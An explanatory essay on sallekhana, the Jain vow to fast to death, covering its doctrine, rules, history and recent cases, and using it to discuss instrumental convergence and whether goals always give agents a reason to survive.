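# Sallekhana, the Jain fast to death, and goals that override self-preservation

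## What is sallekhana, and what does it have to do with self-preservation?

Sallekhana is a vow in Jainism, an ancient Indian religion, to fast to death near the end of life by giving up food and eventually water. A person takes it under a religious teacher, who must first consent. The Sanskrit word means roughly a thinning or scouring out, and Jains apply it to the passions (attachment, aversion, anger, pride, deceit and greed) as much as to the body. Svetambara Jains, one of the religion's two branches, usually call the vow santhara, from a word for a bed or deathbed, and Indian courts also use that name. Another name, samadhi-marana, means death in a state of meditative calm. *The Jain Tradition*, in the University of Utah's Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, describes the vow as the ideal conclusion to a life of gradual withdrawal from ordinary needs.

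Few Jains die this way. The BBC's *Should India's Jains be given the choice to die?* cites an estimate of up to 300 a year across India. The article followed an August 2015 ruling in which the Rajasthan High Court told the authorities to treat the fast as attempted suicide. India's Supreme Court then suspended the ruling.

People who take the vow of sallekhana want something very much and pursue it by fasting to death, often after many years of preparation. This bears on a view held by many people who think about how agents pursue goals, that wanting almost anything gives an agent a reason to stay alive, because it can't achieve anything once it is dead.

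### The Jains

Jainism took shape at least 2,500 years ago. Jains trace their teaching to twenty-four successive teachers, the tirthankaras. The last of them, Mahavira, lived at about the same time as the Buddha and taught in the same region. Both men rejected the Vedas, the scriptures of the Brahman priests, mainly because Vedic ritual involved sacrifices that went against the principle of non-violence.

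India's 2011 census, still the latest, found about 4.5 million Jains, or 0.4% of the population, according to Eastern Mirror's *Assam WB Ukhand witness higher growth in Muslim population*, a news agency report on the official release. The next census runs from 25 January to 28 February 2027 in most of the country, according to Business Standard's *Population Census to be held from Jan 25 to Feb 28, 2027* (2026).

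Even the official count of Jains is less reliable than it looks. Flügel (2006), in *Demographic Trends in Jaina Monasticism*, points out that many Jains have continued to describe themselves as Hindus since the 1881 census first included a category for Jains, and that Jain associations petitioned their members to stop doing so. The census recorded 3.35 million Jains in 1991 and 4.23 million in 2001. Births alone can hardly explain a 26% rise in ten years, so some of it probably reflects a change in how people reported their religion. About another 150,000 Jains lived outside India when Flügel wrote.

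Jains in India live mostly in the west, especially in Maharashtra, and are richer and better educated than the average Indian. About a third of Jain adults have a college degree, compared with 9% of Indians overall, according to *6 facts about Jains in India* (Starr, 2021), a summary of Pew Research Center findings. In Pew's own survey, 92% of Jains called themselves vegetarian, and two-thirds also avoided root vegetables such as onions and garlic, because pulling up the root destroys the whole plant. Pew interviewed only 109 Jains, so its percentages are rough, but they suggest that most Jains apply the doctrine of non-violence to what they eat.

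Jain monks and nuns give up their property, wander for most of the year and live on alms. Flügel put their number in 1999 at 11,737 (2,786 monks and 8,951 nuns). A 2024 press release on the Jain website HereNow4U gives a figure of more than 18,000, but it adds up rounded numbers from different sects, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Flügel had already found the orders growing much faster than the lay population in the late 1980s. In 1990 there was one monk or nun for every 336 lay Jains, a higher proportion than among Buddhists or Christians, so most Jains have seen the life of renunciation up close. Sallekhana may have begun among ascetics, and it spread to householders only gradually.

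Both branches honour sallekhana. They take their names from what their monks wear. Digambara means "sky-clad", and full Digambara monks wear no clothes. Svetambara means "white-clad", and Svetambara monks and nuns wear two pieces of white cloth. Each branch has its own scriptures, and The Pluralism Project's *Jain Renouncers* dates the division to the early centuries BCE. The branches also differ over women. Digambara doctrine treats women as spiritually inferior, and the Digambaras are the only Jain tradition with more monks than nuns. Nobody has counted the lay followers of either branch, although one scholar cited by Flügel guessed that about a third of Jains are Digambara.

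All Jains recognise the same five vows:

- ahimsa, or non-violence towards every living being
- truthfulness
- not taking what nobody has given
- chastity
- giving up possessions

Monks and nuns keep these five vows in full. Lay people keep a milder version, in which chastity means being faithful to one's husband or wife, and non-violence means mainly sparing animals. Monks and nuns must also take care not to injure the minute beings that Jains believe live in earth, water, fire and air. Lay people can add seven supplementary vows. Sallekhana is the last vow for both groups.

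### Souls, karma and release

In Jain belief, nobody created the universe, and it contains countless souls that have always existed and always will. Every living thing has a soul, including people, cows and onions. Each soul is by nature capable of knowing everything, but karma prevents this. Jains understand karma as a kind of matter, too fine to see, that sticks to the soul when someone acts out of passion. Elsewhere in Indian thought, karma is roughly the principle that good and bad deeds come back to the doer, often in a later life.

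Karma keeps the soul in the cycle of rebirth. When a body dies, its soul passes into another one, and the karma it carries determines whether the next life will be better or worse. A soul can stop taking on new karma through restraint and rid itself of old karma through austerity. When no karma is left, the soul is free for good. Jains call this release moksha, and it is their highest goal. Starr describes it as an all-knowing state beyond the cycle of rebirth.

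In this view, death happens to the body, and the soul has been through it many times before. An essay on the website JainQQ argues that the fear of death is greatest for people who take themselves to be their bodies, and that someone who believes in an immortal soul can face dying calmly. But how a person dies still matters. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive explains that the Indian religions share the view that the last moments of a life strongly affect the next one. A death in anger or despair draws in more karma, which is one reason Jains condemn ordinary suicide. They insist that sallekhana is different, though their critics dispute this.

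Jains value being alive because a soul can reach moksha only from a human birth, and human births are rare. A body that can still keep the vows is therefore worth looking after. According to the archive, sallekhana is essentially for circumstances in which life has served its purposes and continuing to live would compromise the person's vows. Terminal illness is the most common case. A devout Jain thus has reason to eat for most of life in order to pursue release, but may have reason to stop near the end for the same purpose.

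### Goals and the reasons they give

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. (An agent, in this sense, is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, and it need not be human.)

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents in general will tend to share certain subgoals, even when their final goals are very different. For example, three people on a bus may all want to keep their phones charged, one because her hospital ward might call, another to film a concert that evening, and the third to use the map in an unfamiliar town. Their final goals have nothing in common, and none of them cares about batteries as such, but a charged phone is useful for nearly everything one might do with a phone. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea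 with artificial agents in mind, but the reasoning is about means and ends and would apply to a person just as well.

Self-preservation is the standard example of a shared subgoal. An agent can usually do more to achieve its final goal if it continues to exist, so almost any final goal gives it a reason to preserve itself, even if it doesn't value its own existence. A goal that an agent can fulfil only by dying looks like a counterexample, because the same means-end reasoning then gives the agent a reason to die.

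Similarly, someone testing how long a phone battery lasts will charge it fully, leave it alone and wait for it to run out. Up to a point, this person guards the battery as carefully as the nurse does.

Most deaths for a cause are poor counterexamples to the idea that having a goal gives a person a reason to survive. A father who drowns while getting his daughter out of a river wanted her to be safe, and he had every reason to survive if he could. A person who kills himself in despair is a poor counterexample too, because he may no longer have any goal that he expects the future to serve. Jains say that neither description fits sallekhana. The BBC article quotes a Jain nun from William Dalrymple's book *Nine Lives*, who says that one takes the vow "to gain and attain something new". She is a committed ascetic explaining her own tradition to a visitor, so she is a good source on what the vow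 is supposed to be but a weaker one on what the people who take it are thinking. If her account is right, the person fasting has a goal, looks forward to it, and cannot complete the vow and survive.

According to the archive, Jains hold that the purpose of sallekhana is to purify the soul. The person fasting expects death and accepts it as the outcome of the austerities, but should not seek or wish for it. Whether the fast surrenders the self or cares for it depends on what one takes the self to be. A Jain who believes that the soul is eternal does not expect to stop existing when the fast ends, and might say that the vow is a way of caring for the only part of a person that lasts. An outsider who doubts that there are souls sees someone giving up everything they have.

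### Three ways of wanting to live

"Wanting to live" can mean several things, and people arguing about self-preservation often switch between them. Suppose a widower in his eighties is preparing his late wife's letters for publication. When a car comes at him as he crosses the road, he jumps back before he has had time to think. He takes his heart tablets every morning because the edition will take another two years and nobody else can read her handwriting. He may also want to go on living whether or not he has the letters to finish.

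The jump comes from an evolved drive to live. People have this drive because animals that did not flinch, flee or feel hunger left fewer descendants. It works without reasoning and does not depend on what the person is trying to achieve. It also persists when the person has decided to act against it, so someone who has resolved to fast still gets hungry.

He takes the tablets out of a reasoned wish to live for the sake of a goal. That wish is only as strong as the work's need for him to stay alive. If the book came out tomorrow, or a colleague learned to read the handwriting, he would need another reason to take them.

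If he wants to be alive whatever happens to the book, living is one of his final goals. Arguments about means and ends cannot create or remove this wish, because it does not depend on any other goal. Some people plainly have it, and some seem to lose it in old age without being unhappy.

Instrumental convergence concerns only the reasoned wish to stay alive. It would hold even for an agent that had no instincts and did not value existence for its own sake, provided that the agent wanted something and could work out how to get it. A Jain who keeps the vow through hunger shows that training and conviction can overcome the evolved drive to survive, but this is not evidence against instrumental convergence. The Jain's attitude is also evidence against the idea that everybody values life for its own sake, but instrumental convergence does not depend on that idea. The case bears on instrumental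 convergence only where the person asks whether staying alive still serves release from karma and concludes that it no longer does.

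## Who may take the vow, and what does it require?

Jain texts list the circumstances in which a person may fast to death, and the supervising teacher must agree that they apply. The rules come from different centuries, and the oldest concern only monks, so they do not always match.

### The four occasions

The list that modern writers repeat most often comes from the *Ratnakaranda Sravakacara*, a manual of conduct for lay people by the Digambara teacher Samantabhadra. Tukol (1976), in *Sallekhana is Not Suicide*, thinks that he probably lived in the second century AD, though others date the manual later. Tukol was an Indian judge who wrote his book to prove the claim in its title, so he is a better guide to the rules than to their merits. In his translation, a person may give up the body by fasting, for the sake of religious discipline, in four situations:

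- an unavoidable calamity
- severe drought
- old age
- an incurable disease

The verse can be read as requiring irreversible decline, not just old age. In Vijay K. Jain's translation, in *Ratnakarandaka Shravakachar*, the words "from which there is no escape" follow the whole list, and Tukol's paraphrase of the verse attaches a similar phrase to old age.

In *Jain Voluntary Death as a Model for Secular End-of-Life Care*, Hillman argues that the four situations belong together because each can leave a person unable to carry out religious duties. A longer list from another early authority, Sivarya, quoted on HereNow4U, also includes failing eyesight, failing hearing and legs too weak for a wandering life. Monks need to see the path to avoid treading on insects, and they have to walk to collect alms.

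Disability need not lead to the vow, however. Hillman notes that the orders may excuse ascetics from wandering if they can no longer walk. In Jaipur he saw a sort of three-wheeled bicycle that lets one monk or nun push another from place to place.

Tukol also retells a legend about Samantabhadra himself, who had an incurable disease that kept him from living by his religious rules. He asked his teacher for permission to take the vow. The teacher refused because he foresaw that Samantabhadra had a long time to live and important books to write. The legend illustrates the rule that meeting one of Samantabhadra's four conditions, as he did, does not entitle a person to the vow unless they are close to death.

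### Wishing to live and wishing to die

The *Tattvartha Sutra*, a summary of Jain doctrine in short aphorisms, dates from between the second and fifth centuries AD. It has one line on the vow, which the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive gives as "The householder courts voluntary death at the end of his life." In one English edition, *Tattvartha Sutram*, the commentary treats the vow as a supplement to the householder's twelve other vows. Pujyapada, a sixth-century Digambara monk, took one word in the line to mean observing the vow with pleasure, and concluded that nobody can force sallekhana on an unwilling person.

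Later in the same chapter comes a list of five faults that spoil the vow. Vijay K. Jain, in *Tattvartha Sutra*, explains them as follows:

- desire for life, or longing to live longer
- desire for death, or longing for it to come quickly
- attachment to friends, or dwelling on good times with them
- attachment to pleasures, or dwelling on past enjoyments
- longing for enjoyment in the future

Someone who has agreed to fast to death must therefore try neither to hasten death nor to delay it. The much older *Acaranga Sutra*, the first book of Svetambara scripture, likewise tells a monk that he "should not long for life, nor wish for death".

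The lists of faults vary. Bhargav notes in *Jaina Ethics* that Samantabhadra lists fear in place of the memory of past pleasures. Tukol explains this fear as worry about how one will bear the pain of dying. A Svetambara list counts longing for this world and longing for the next as separate faults. Both lists include the desire to live and the desire to die. Commentators also disagree about what the desire to live includes. Pujyapada took it to mean reluctance to leave the body, while the medieval writer Asadhara thought it included wanting to stay and hear praise from the people around the deathbed.

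An onlooker can see whether someone is eating but not whether they hope to die, so the rule against wanting death depends on the honesty of the person fasting and on how well the teacher knows them.

### Khandaga's death

Svetambara scripture contains many stories of people who fasted to death. Colette Caillat found in *Fasting Unto Death According to the Jaina Tradition* that most of them follow the pattern of the legend of a monk called Khandaga.

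Khandaga is a learned brahmin who notices gaps in his own tradition. He hears Mahavira preach, including a sermon that contrasts a fool's death with a wise man's, and becomes a monk. He studies the scriptures and, with Mahavira's permission, takes on increasingly harsh austerities, which leave him very weak. One night, during a vigil, he reflects that his body is failing, but that he still has energy and willpower and Mahavira is still there to guide him. He decides to take the vow while this remains true.

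In the morning he goes to Mahavira, who already knows what he has decided and gives his permission. Khandaga repeats the five vows and asks forgiveness of anyone he has wronged. He climbs Mount Vipula, near Rajgir, with a group of experienced elders, pays homage to the saints, and renounces food and drink. Then he waits for death without eagerness. After he dies, the elders take his robe and bowl back to Mahavira, who tells them that Khandaga will be a god in one of the highest heavens, then live once more on earth in another land before reaching moksha.

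The story consists largely of stock phrases that recur in the lives of other saints, so it is good evidence of what early Jains admired but not of what any particular monk did. It also fits Samantabhadra's list badly, because Khandaga has no disease and his weakness comes from his own austerities. Although this is the model death, he must live two more lives before he is released from rebirth, the first of them far less austere than his time on Mount Vipula.

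### Three forms of fasting death

The *Acaranga Sutra*, which the archive dates to about the third or second century BC, describes three forms of fasting death for monks. Caillat distinguishes them by how far the monk also gives up movement, and Hillman adds who may look after him.

| Form | Movement | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Renunciation of food (*bhaktapratyakhyana*) | No special limit | From himself and from others |
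| *Ingita-marana* | Only within a small area | From himself only |
| *Padapopagamana* | None, as far as possible | From nobody, including himself |

The *Acaranga* ranks the forms in this order, from lowest to highest. But its closing verse recommends any of them, so a monk who chose the first would not have failed. A sermon in Khandaga's legend recognises only the first and last forms.

Jain commentators said the name of the third form means lying still "like a felled tree". Hermann Jacobi, who translated the *Acaranga* in 1884, rejected this explanation. He thought the word was the Jain version of a term brahmins used for a similar death. If he was right, early Jains shared at least some vocabulary for such deaths with the brahmins, whose rituals they rejected.

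In theory, a monk who chose the strictest form received no help, but in the legends elders surround the dying saint, and in one story they serve him without flinching. Caillat wonders whether this kinder picture was added later.

She also writes that Jains permit only one form of suicide, death by fasting. The same chapter of the *Acaranga* has an exception, in which a monk who is about to lose his chastity against his will may apparently end his life by other means. In a note, Jacobi describes this as better than breaking the vow but says it only postpones the last struggle for release. This was an emergency rule for monks, and later manuals do not treat such a death as a form of sallekhana.

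### How the rules became milder

Caillat's main finding is that the conditions for taking the vow changed over time. In the *Acaranga*, a monk must train for years under increasingly harsh discipline and test his progress at each stage. He lives alone in the forest, reduces his belongings and learns to regard his body as separate from himself. He begins the final fast only when he is sure he can follow the rules perfectly. According to Jacobi's notes, the usual preparation is twelve years of penance.

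Much later, Svetambara writers produced a group of short works known as the Painnayas, or "Miscellanea". Some of these contain little about lifelong training and deal mainly with circumstances such as old age, illness and material hardship. In them, the ceremonies of the last days apparently make up for much of the training a person has missed. The same works also treat monks and lay people together. According to Caillat, nineteenth-century digests of the rules follow these later texts.

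The change was not complete. The *Acaranga* already has a passage for a monk too ill to keep up his austerities, and Caillat thinks the milder ceremonies still presuppose some training. But the later rules made the vow possible for people who could never have met the earlier standard, such as a shopkeeper in her seventies with a fatal illness.

Lay people already had their own legends. In the *Upasaka-Dashah*, a Svetambara book about ten lay followers, a very rich man named Ananda takes the householder's vows from Mahavira and keeps them for fourteen years. He decides that his business and social duties are holding him back, puts his eldest son in charge and moves to a fasting hall on the edge of the city. After several more years of austerity, he decides to take the vow of sallekhana.

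Ananda then gains supernatural sight and tells Gautama, one of Mahavira's chief disciples, how far he can see. Gautama says that no layman can see that far and tells him to do penance for exaggerating. Ananda replies that nobody should do penance for telling the truth. Gautama takes the question to Mahavira, who decides that Gautama should do the penance. The story must have pleased lay listeners. Its moral seems to be that a householder can make more spiritual progress than a monk might be willing to admit.

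Jain teachers disagreed about how much like a monk a layperson should become at the end of life. According to Bhargav, the medieval teacher Vasunandin saw no need for a dying householder to take the full monastic vows. Samantabhadra and Asadhara thought the vows were obligatory. They also recommended the nudity of a full Digambara monk, even for women at this last stage.

### From the request to the deathbed

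In the later texts, the vow is a ceremony with a set order, starting with the person's own request. Hillman stresses that nobody else should suggest or encourage the vow, and that the teacher may refuse the request. According to the archive, the teacher has to judge whether the person has the discipline and spiritual development for such a long effort, while Tukol puts more weight on how near death is.

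Tukol writes that a monk's preparation takes twelve years and should deal with the passions before it weakens the body. He cites the teacher Viranandi, who advised monks to choose a district where the king was religious and the people were devout and not poor, so that nothing would disturb the fast.

In the translation in Tukol's appendix, Samantabhadra tells people to give up love, hatred and attachment to possessions before taking the vow. They should also forgive their relatives and others, ask for forgiveness "by sweet words", and confess to the teacher every wrong they have committed, instigated or agreed to.

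In the Painnayas, the person announces the decision in front of the teacher, renews the Jain vows and takes their place on the deathbed, which marks their departure from ordinary life. They give away everything they own, and monks hand over even the religious equipment they no longer need. Hillman compares these steps to the ceremony of becoming a monk or nun.

The teacher stays until the end, reminding the person of Jain doctrine and of saints who died in this way. The *Candavejjhaya*, one of the Painnayas, explains that even firm and wise people may slip into error against their will when death is close, so nobody should count on managing alone.

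Sivarya recommends that forty-eight monks look after a dying monk, in twelve groups of four. Some nurse him or read scripture to him. Others guard the door, receive visitors, keep watch at night, assess the mood of the country and debate with followers of rival doctrines. Few monasteries can have had forty-eight people to spare, and Sivarya allows for fewer, but he insists on at least two.

Relatives say goodbye and then, in principle, keep away, because their grief might upset the dying person and revive attachments that the vow requires giving up. Hillman, who writes from experience of hospital care, thinks some patients outside Jainism might also prefer this. But he objects to another part of the Jain system, arguing that hospitals should never judge whether a life is worth continuing by whether the patient can still perform duties that depend on physical ability.

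### Temporary and lifelong vows

Jains can take any vow, including a vow to fast, for a limited period or for life. Many Jains fast for limited periods as part of ordinary religious life. Digambaras call the lifelong form of sallekhana *yama* sallekhana, and a person who takes this vow gives up food permanently.

The difference affects how one reads the *Acaranga*. In Jacobi's translation, the sick monk carries out "the religious death called *itvara*". Caillat takes *itvara* to mean a temporary fast. The traditional commentary, as Jacobi reports it, seems closer to her reading, at least in practical effect. According to the commentary, the monk acts as if he had begun a fast to death, in the hope that the illness will pass. He returns to his former life if it does, but dying would also be for the best.

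The sources describe stricter rules for a lifelong vow. Hillman says that nobody can take it back, and quotes the scholar Padmanabh Jaini as saying that if an apparently fatal illness gets better during a gradual fast, the person must still keep for life the restrictions they have already accepted. Jaini thinks this is why people usually put off the vow of total fasting until death is clearly near.

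During the preparatory stage, by contrast, a person can stop. Hillman cites a verse of the *Acaranga* under which a monk who falls ill while living on little food should start eating again. Tukol places the same permission in the first of the three forms, which would let a monk turn back after the fast to death had begun. Hillman's reading fits the text better, since Jacobi's notes put the start of the first form a few verses later.

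All these sources describe a religious rule. Breaking it means breaking a vow, which is serious for a Jain, but the rule makes nobody else responsible for enforcing it. Whether relatives or attendants have ever kept someone from stopping the fast is a separate factual question.

### How old is the practice?

Jain tradition holds that Mahavira's parents died by sallekhana. The best-known early case is Chandragupta Maurya, the emperor who ruled much of India around 300 BC. He is supposed to have gone south with the monk Bhadrabahu to escape a famine, and to have fasted to death at Sravana Belgola in what is now Karnataka. Tukol calls the migration "an undisputed fact of history", but the earliest inscriptions he cites as evidence date from about AD 650, more than nine centuries after the event, and the most detailed of them does not mention Chandragupta.

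Firmer evidence comes from memorials to less famous people. A rock inscription at Tirunatharkunru, Tamil Nadu, records that a monk named Chandranandi fasted to death there. Ekambarnathan and Sivprakasham's *Jaina Inscriptions in Tamilnadu* dates the inscription to the fifth or sixth century, while *Jaina Archaeological Heritage of Tamilnadu* dates it to the fourth.

Sravana Belgola has the largest group of epitaphs. Tukol reports that R. Narasimhachar, who edited the site's inscriptions, counted eighty epitaphs dating from about 600 to 1809. Sixty-four commemorate men, mostly monks, and sixteen commemorate women, mostly nuns. Only three use the word sallekhana, and several others use different names for the same kind of death. Caillat reports that over fifty of the site's inscriptions date from the seventh and eighth centuries.

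These figures show who received a memorial, not necessarily who took the vow. A monk with devoted followers was more likely to receive one than a farmer's widow. At Satrunjaya, in Gujarat, a rich lay follower built a shrine where the monk Sangamasiddha had died in 1006. According to its inscription, the follower hoped to gain religious merit by building it.

Lay people appear in the record, including members of royal families. Caillat mentions the last king of the Rashtrakuta dynasty, who died in 982, and King Kumarapala of Gujarat in the twelfth century. According to the archive, by about the twelfth century the vow was no longer even an ideal for most lay Jains. When Lewis Rice published the first inscriptions from Sravana Belgola in 1873, he found it hard to tell whether anyone still fasted to death, although people in Mysore admitted that some did when they were ill or close to death.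 The French scholars Marie-Simone and Louis Renou witnessed such a death in Rajasthan in the 1940s.

### Muni Shrutasagara

A modern life can fit the old pattern. In *From Engineer To Ascetic*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports the death at 80 of the Digambara monk Muni Shrutasagara ("Muni" is a monk's title). Born Subhashchandra Jain in Madhya Pradesh in 1945, he took a degree in mechanical engineering and in 1968 founded Anil Industries, which made farm equipment. He married the following year and had two children.

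After his wife died in 2012, he gave more and more of his time to religion. He reached the seventh of the eleven stages open to a devout householder, and in May 2019, aged 73, he became a monk. In early June 2026, with his health declining, he took the yama vow with his teachers' blessing. He died later that month at Kasabe Digraj, a village in the Sangli district of Maharashtra. His teacher Acharya Suyashasagara and other monks were with him, and family members had come to be near him in his last days.

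Like Ananda, he had run a business and moved through the householder's stages before taking the vow, and like Khandaga he died as a monk under a teacher's guidance. His poor health would also have met the later rules.

The setting was less secluded than the one Viranandi recommended. An earlier report, *Jain Monk Kshapakraj Munishri Shrutasagarji Maharaj Begins 'Yam Sallekhana'* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), describes a festival in honour of the vow that was drawing thousands of people, many of whom wanted a last blessing. The organisers asked visitors to keep absolute silence to avoid disturbing the monk. Asadhara may have had this sort of occasion in mind when he warned against wanting to hear the praise of people around the deathbed.

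Both reports are short and admiring. They differ on the monk's name, and the earlier one calls him Anil Jain, perhaps through confusion with the company. Much of their detail comes from Manish Modi, a publisher with family ties to the monk. Eyewitnesses told Ramakrishnan that the monk died peacefully and in meditation, but neither article quotes the monk on why he took the vow.

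## Why does a religion of non-violence honour death by fasting?

Jains honour the fast mainly because they think it helps rid the soul of karma. Many also point out that a living body cannot avoid harming other beings, and that a person who has stopped eating harms fewer of them. The argument about harm is easier for outsiders to understand, but classical writers on the fast rely much more on karma.

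### How karma sticks

Umasvami's *Tattvartha Sutra*, which contains the single line on the vow, also explains in detail how passion makes karma stick. Pujyapada's commentary compares this to digestion, saying that the soul absorbs karma to match the strength of its passions, just as the stomach absorbs the food that suits it.

A person's actions, words and thoughts draw in karma and determine its kind and amount. Passion determines how long the karma stays and how strongly the soul will feel its results. If two gardeners each cut a worm in half, one by accident while digging carefully and the other while hacking at the ground in a temper, the same kind of karma may reach both, but it will stay longer with the angry one. If someone could act without passion, the karma would not prolong the cycle of rebirth. In Jain's translation of Umasvami, such karma even shortens the cycle.

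Even small passions can affect a person's rebirth. The anthropologist James Laidlaw, who did fieldwork among Jains in Jaipur in the 1980s and 1990s, found a story in a children's book about a man who was proud all his life of peeling mangoes so that the skin came off in one piece. He was reborn as a criminal and sentenced to be skinned alive.

Passion binds karma to the soul, and karma in turn gives rise to passion. Pujyapada concludes that this cycle had no beginning, because a soul without karma would have no passions to bind karma to it. The same reasoning explains why moksha is permanent, since a soul that has lost all its karma cannot acquire more.

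### Keeping karma out and getting rid of it

Pujyapada also compares the soul taking in karma to a ship with a hole in its keel. The passengers will drown unless somebody closes the hole, and restraint closes it. Restraint includes controlling what one does, says and thinks, moving carefully to avoid crushing anything, reflecting on how briefly everything lasts, and putting up with hunger, insects and insults. He rejects all other methods, including pilgrimages, bathing in holy water, worshipping gods to win favours, and even offering one's own head in sacrifice, because none of them removes the attachment and aversion that let karma in.

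Preventing new karma from entering the soul does not remove the karma already there. To remove it, Jains practise austerities, above all fasting. They often describe this as burning karma away. Laidlaw connects this image with the fire sacrifices of the brahmins, which Jains replaced with a sacrifice performed inside one's own body.

Karma also wears off on its own as it produces its effects, but most beings respond to those effects with fear or anger and so take on more. Pujyapada thinks people make progress only if they endure hardship deliberately and calmly. Vicaksan-sri-ji, a nun who died in Jaipur in the early 1980s, applied this idea to her breast cancer. She believed she had brought the illness on herself by wrongs in an earlier life, and refused treatment despite her doctors' advice and her followers' pleas. She asked her followers to be pleased for her, because she saw the pain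 as progress towards release. She took the vow of sallekhana near the end of her life, which Laidlaw considers only a small step beyond what she was already doing.

Pujyapada himself raises an objection to this. Umasvami lists suffering, in oneself or in others, among the things that draw in karma and lead to more suffering, yet Jains pull out their hair, fast and stand in the sun. Pujyapada replies that suffering has this effect only when it comes from passions such as anger. A kind surgeon who operates on a monk's painful boil hurts him but does nothing wrong, and neither does a monk who practises austerities calmly.

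This reply depends heavily on the person's state of mind. On Pujyapada's account, someone who starved themselves out of self-hatred would be taking on karma.

Desire causes a similar problem. Laidlaw found that Jains think a fast for a worldly purpose, such as passing an exam or keeping one's family healthy, does little for the soul and may even hold it back. Kalghatgi, in *Jaina View of Life*, adds that fasting to death to get something from other people is a kind of coercion and so violates non-violence. But a person who fasts to be released also wants something. Laidlaw thinks the vow offers a way round this. The person decides once, in public, and the vow then determines what they will do, so they no longer have to keep wanting to do it. This fits the rule that someone who has taken the vow should not long for death.

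Jains divide the soul's progress into fourteen stages. According to Pujyapada, passions last until the tenth stage, and some activity of body, speech or mind continues until the thirteenth. In the fourteenth, just before moksha, all activity has stopped and no karma comes in. A person who lies still, has given up food and has stopped wanting things looks rather like someone in this final stage. That may be one reason Jains admire the fast so much, although an onlooker cannot tell whether the person's mind is also still.

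### The last moments

Jains believe that the soul enters its next body at the instant of death, so anything that might improve the next life has to happen before then. Laidlaw noticed that Jains in Jaipur follow nearly all the funeral customs of Hindus of similar caste and class, but because of this belief they leave out the offerings that a Hindu son makes to sustain a parent's soul on the way to its next birth.

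Pujyapada says that cruel thoughts at the time of death contribute to rebirth in hell, and sorrowful ones to rebirth as an animal or plant. Dying without distress contributes to a human birth. But he mentions these alongside lifelong habits such as killing, cheating and clinging to possessions, so he can't have thought that dying calmly would cancel out a life of cruelty.

Other Jain writers put more emphasis on a person's state of mind at death. One compares a person whose mind is impure in the last hour to a king who trains with weapons for twelve years and then faints on the battlefield. Dying calmly is also difficult. Caillat explains that Jains think of death as a kind of explosion of the atoms of life, which can badly disturb the mind of someone who panics.

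A person who takes the vow expects death and prepares for it with a teacher's help. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive describes this as "a measure of control" over the passage from one life to the next. Someone who dies suddenly cannot prepare in this way, however well they have lived.

### A world full of living things

Laidlaw argues that the fast also follows from non-violence. In the Jain view, the world is so full of minute beings that even a plant destroys creatures in the soil as it feeds. A human body kills such beings whenever it moves, and even just by staying alive.

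Devout Jains try to see the world in this way. One day during the monsoon, a lay teacher broke off a lesson to show Laidlaw the flooded street outside, where people were wading to work and trying to start their scooters. "Today there is much violence being done," he said. He meant that the people were killing the creatures in the water. Jain monks and nuns would stay indoors that day and go without food, because they could not go out to collect alms.

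Jain monks and nuns perform a rite of confession twice a day, stopping repeatedly to gently sweep away any insects they might otherwise hurt. They begin by confessing to the harm they are about to do by performing the rite. In principle, they would also have to confess to the harm done by that confession, and so on for ever. Laidlaw thinks this leads logically to the fast to death, since a person can avoid doing any harm only by ceasing to act and to live in a body.

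The people Laidlaw met usually explained their religion by telling him about somebody who had lived it well. One such person was Amarchand-ji Nahar, who had died in Jaipur a few years before Laidlaw first went there. He was a successful businessman who retired early and left the business to his sons. For his last several years he lived in a tiny, windowless room in the family mansion, with a thin mattress, a wooden bowl, and a clock so he knew when to pray. He never became a monk, but he was stricter than some monks. He fasted often, and other Jains came to him for advice about their own fasts. In old age he took the vow of sallekhana. People came from all around to see him, and he died sitting in meditation.

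A Jain nun told Laidlaw that her father, who had fasted to death, was a "real Jain" and that his skull cracked by itself when he died. At cremations in Jaipur, a son breaks his parent's skull to let the soul out, and Laidlaw takes her to mean that her father did not need this done for him. Because she was a proud daughter and Laidlaw had not seen the death himself, her story is better evidence of what Jains hope for from the fast than of how her father died.

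Amarchand-ji's life shows how the fast can seem a natural next step to someone who has spent years giving things up. But Laidlaw's argument from harm has a gap. If Jains are right about rebirth, the soul moves at death straight into another body, which will also have to feed and might do more harm, as a tiger's would. Only moksha ends the harm for good. Non-violence therefore gives a Jain a reason to seek moksha, but a reason to fast to death only if the fast brings moksha closer, which depends on karma.

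Pujyapada also thinks that people can do a lot to limit harm while they are alive. A monk who takes care over how he walks, speaks, eats and puts things down keeps out the karma that carelessness would bring in. This makes sense because Jain writers define violence mainly by the passion behind it. Pujyapada defends the vow with the example of a merchant and does not mention the creatures that a living body kills.

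### The merchant's storehouse

Pujyapada's commentary on the line about the vow, translated by Jain (2018) in *Tattvartha Sutra (with commentary)*, describes a merchant who buys, stores and sells goods and does not want to lose his storehouse. If something threatens it, he does his best to protect it. If he cannot save the building, he tries at least to save the goods.

In the comparison, the goods are a householder's vows and the storehouse is his body. He does not want to lose his body, because his vows depend on it. When it is in danger, he tries to protect it without breaking his vows. If he cannot, he protects the vows.

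The comparison gives a Jain good reasons to look after the body. A healthy Jain who neglected it would be making a mistake similar to that of a merchant who let the rain in while the shelves were full. In the same commentary, Pujyapada says that a monk accepts useful food to keep his body intact, much as one greases an axle or puts ointment on a wound. Kalghatgi likewise thinks that Jains should care for the everyday self and direct its energy towards moksha.

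But the body is only a means, and there are limits to what a person should do to preserve it. One is that a householder may not break his vows to save himself, even long before death is near. For example, he might refuse a medicine made from meat, even if it was likely to work. The other limit comes when nothing permissible will save the body, which by then is no longer useful for the purpose that made it worth protecting.

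The comparison is less convincing about how the body is lost. The merchant's building will burn down whatever he does, and he does nothing to make it burn faster, but someone who stops eating may die sooner as a result. Pujyapada could reply that the person has only given up on repairs that were no longer working. That reply is reasonable if death is very near, but less so if the person is old and frail and might live several more years.

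It is also not obvious why a person who simply died of the illness would lose the goods. One reason is that a failing body may force people to break their vows, and pain and fear may spoil their last thoughts. Jain's edition of Samantabhadra's manual contains the stronger claim that without the fast, all the virtue built up in this life goes to waste. This seems exaggerated, because nothing in Pujyapada's account of karma suggests that a bad death brings back karma a person has already shed. But a bad death could lead to a life as an animal, with little chance of further progress.

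### What the fast is expected to achieve

According to Jain doctrine, nobody born in our part of the world in the present age can reach moksha when they die, even by taking the vow.

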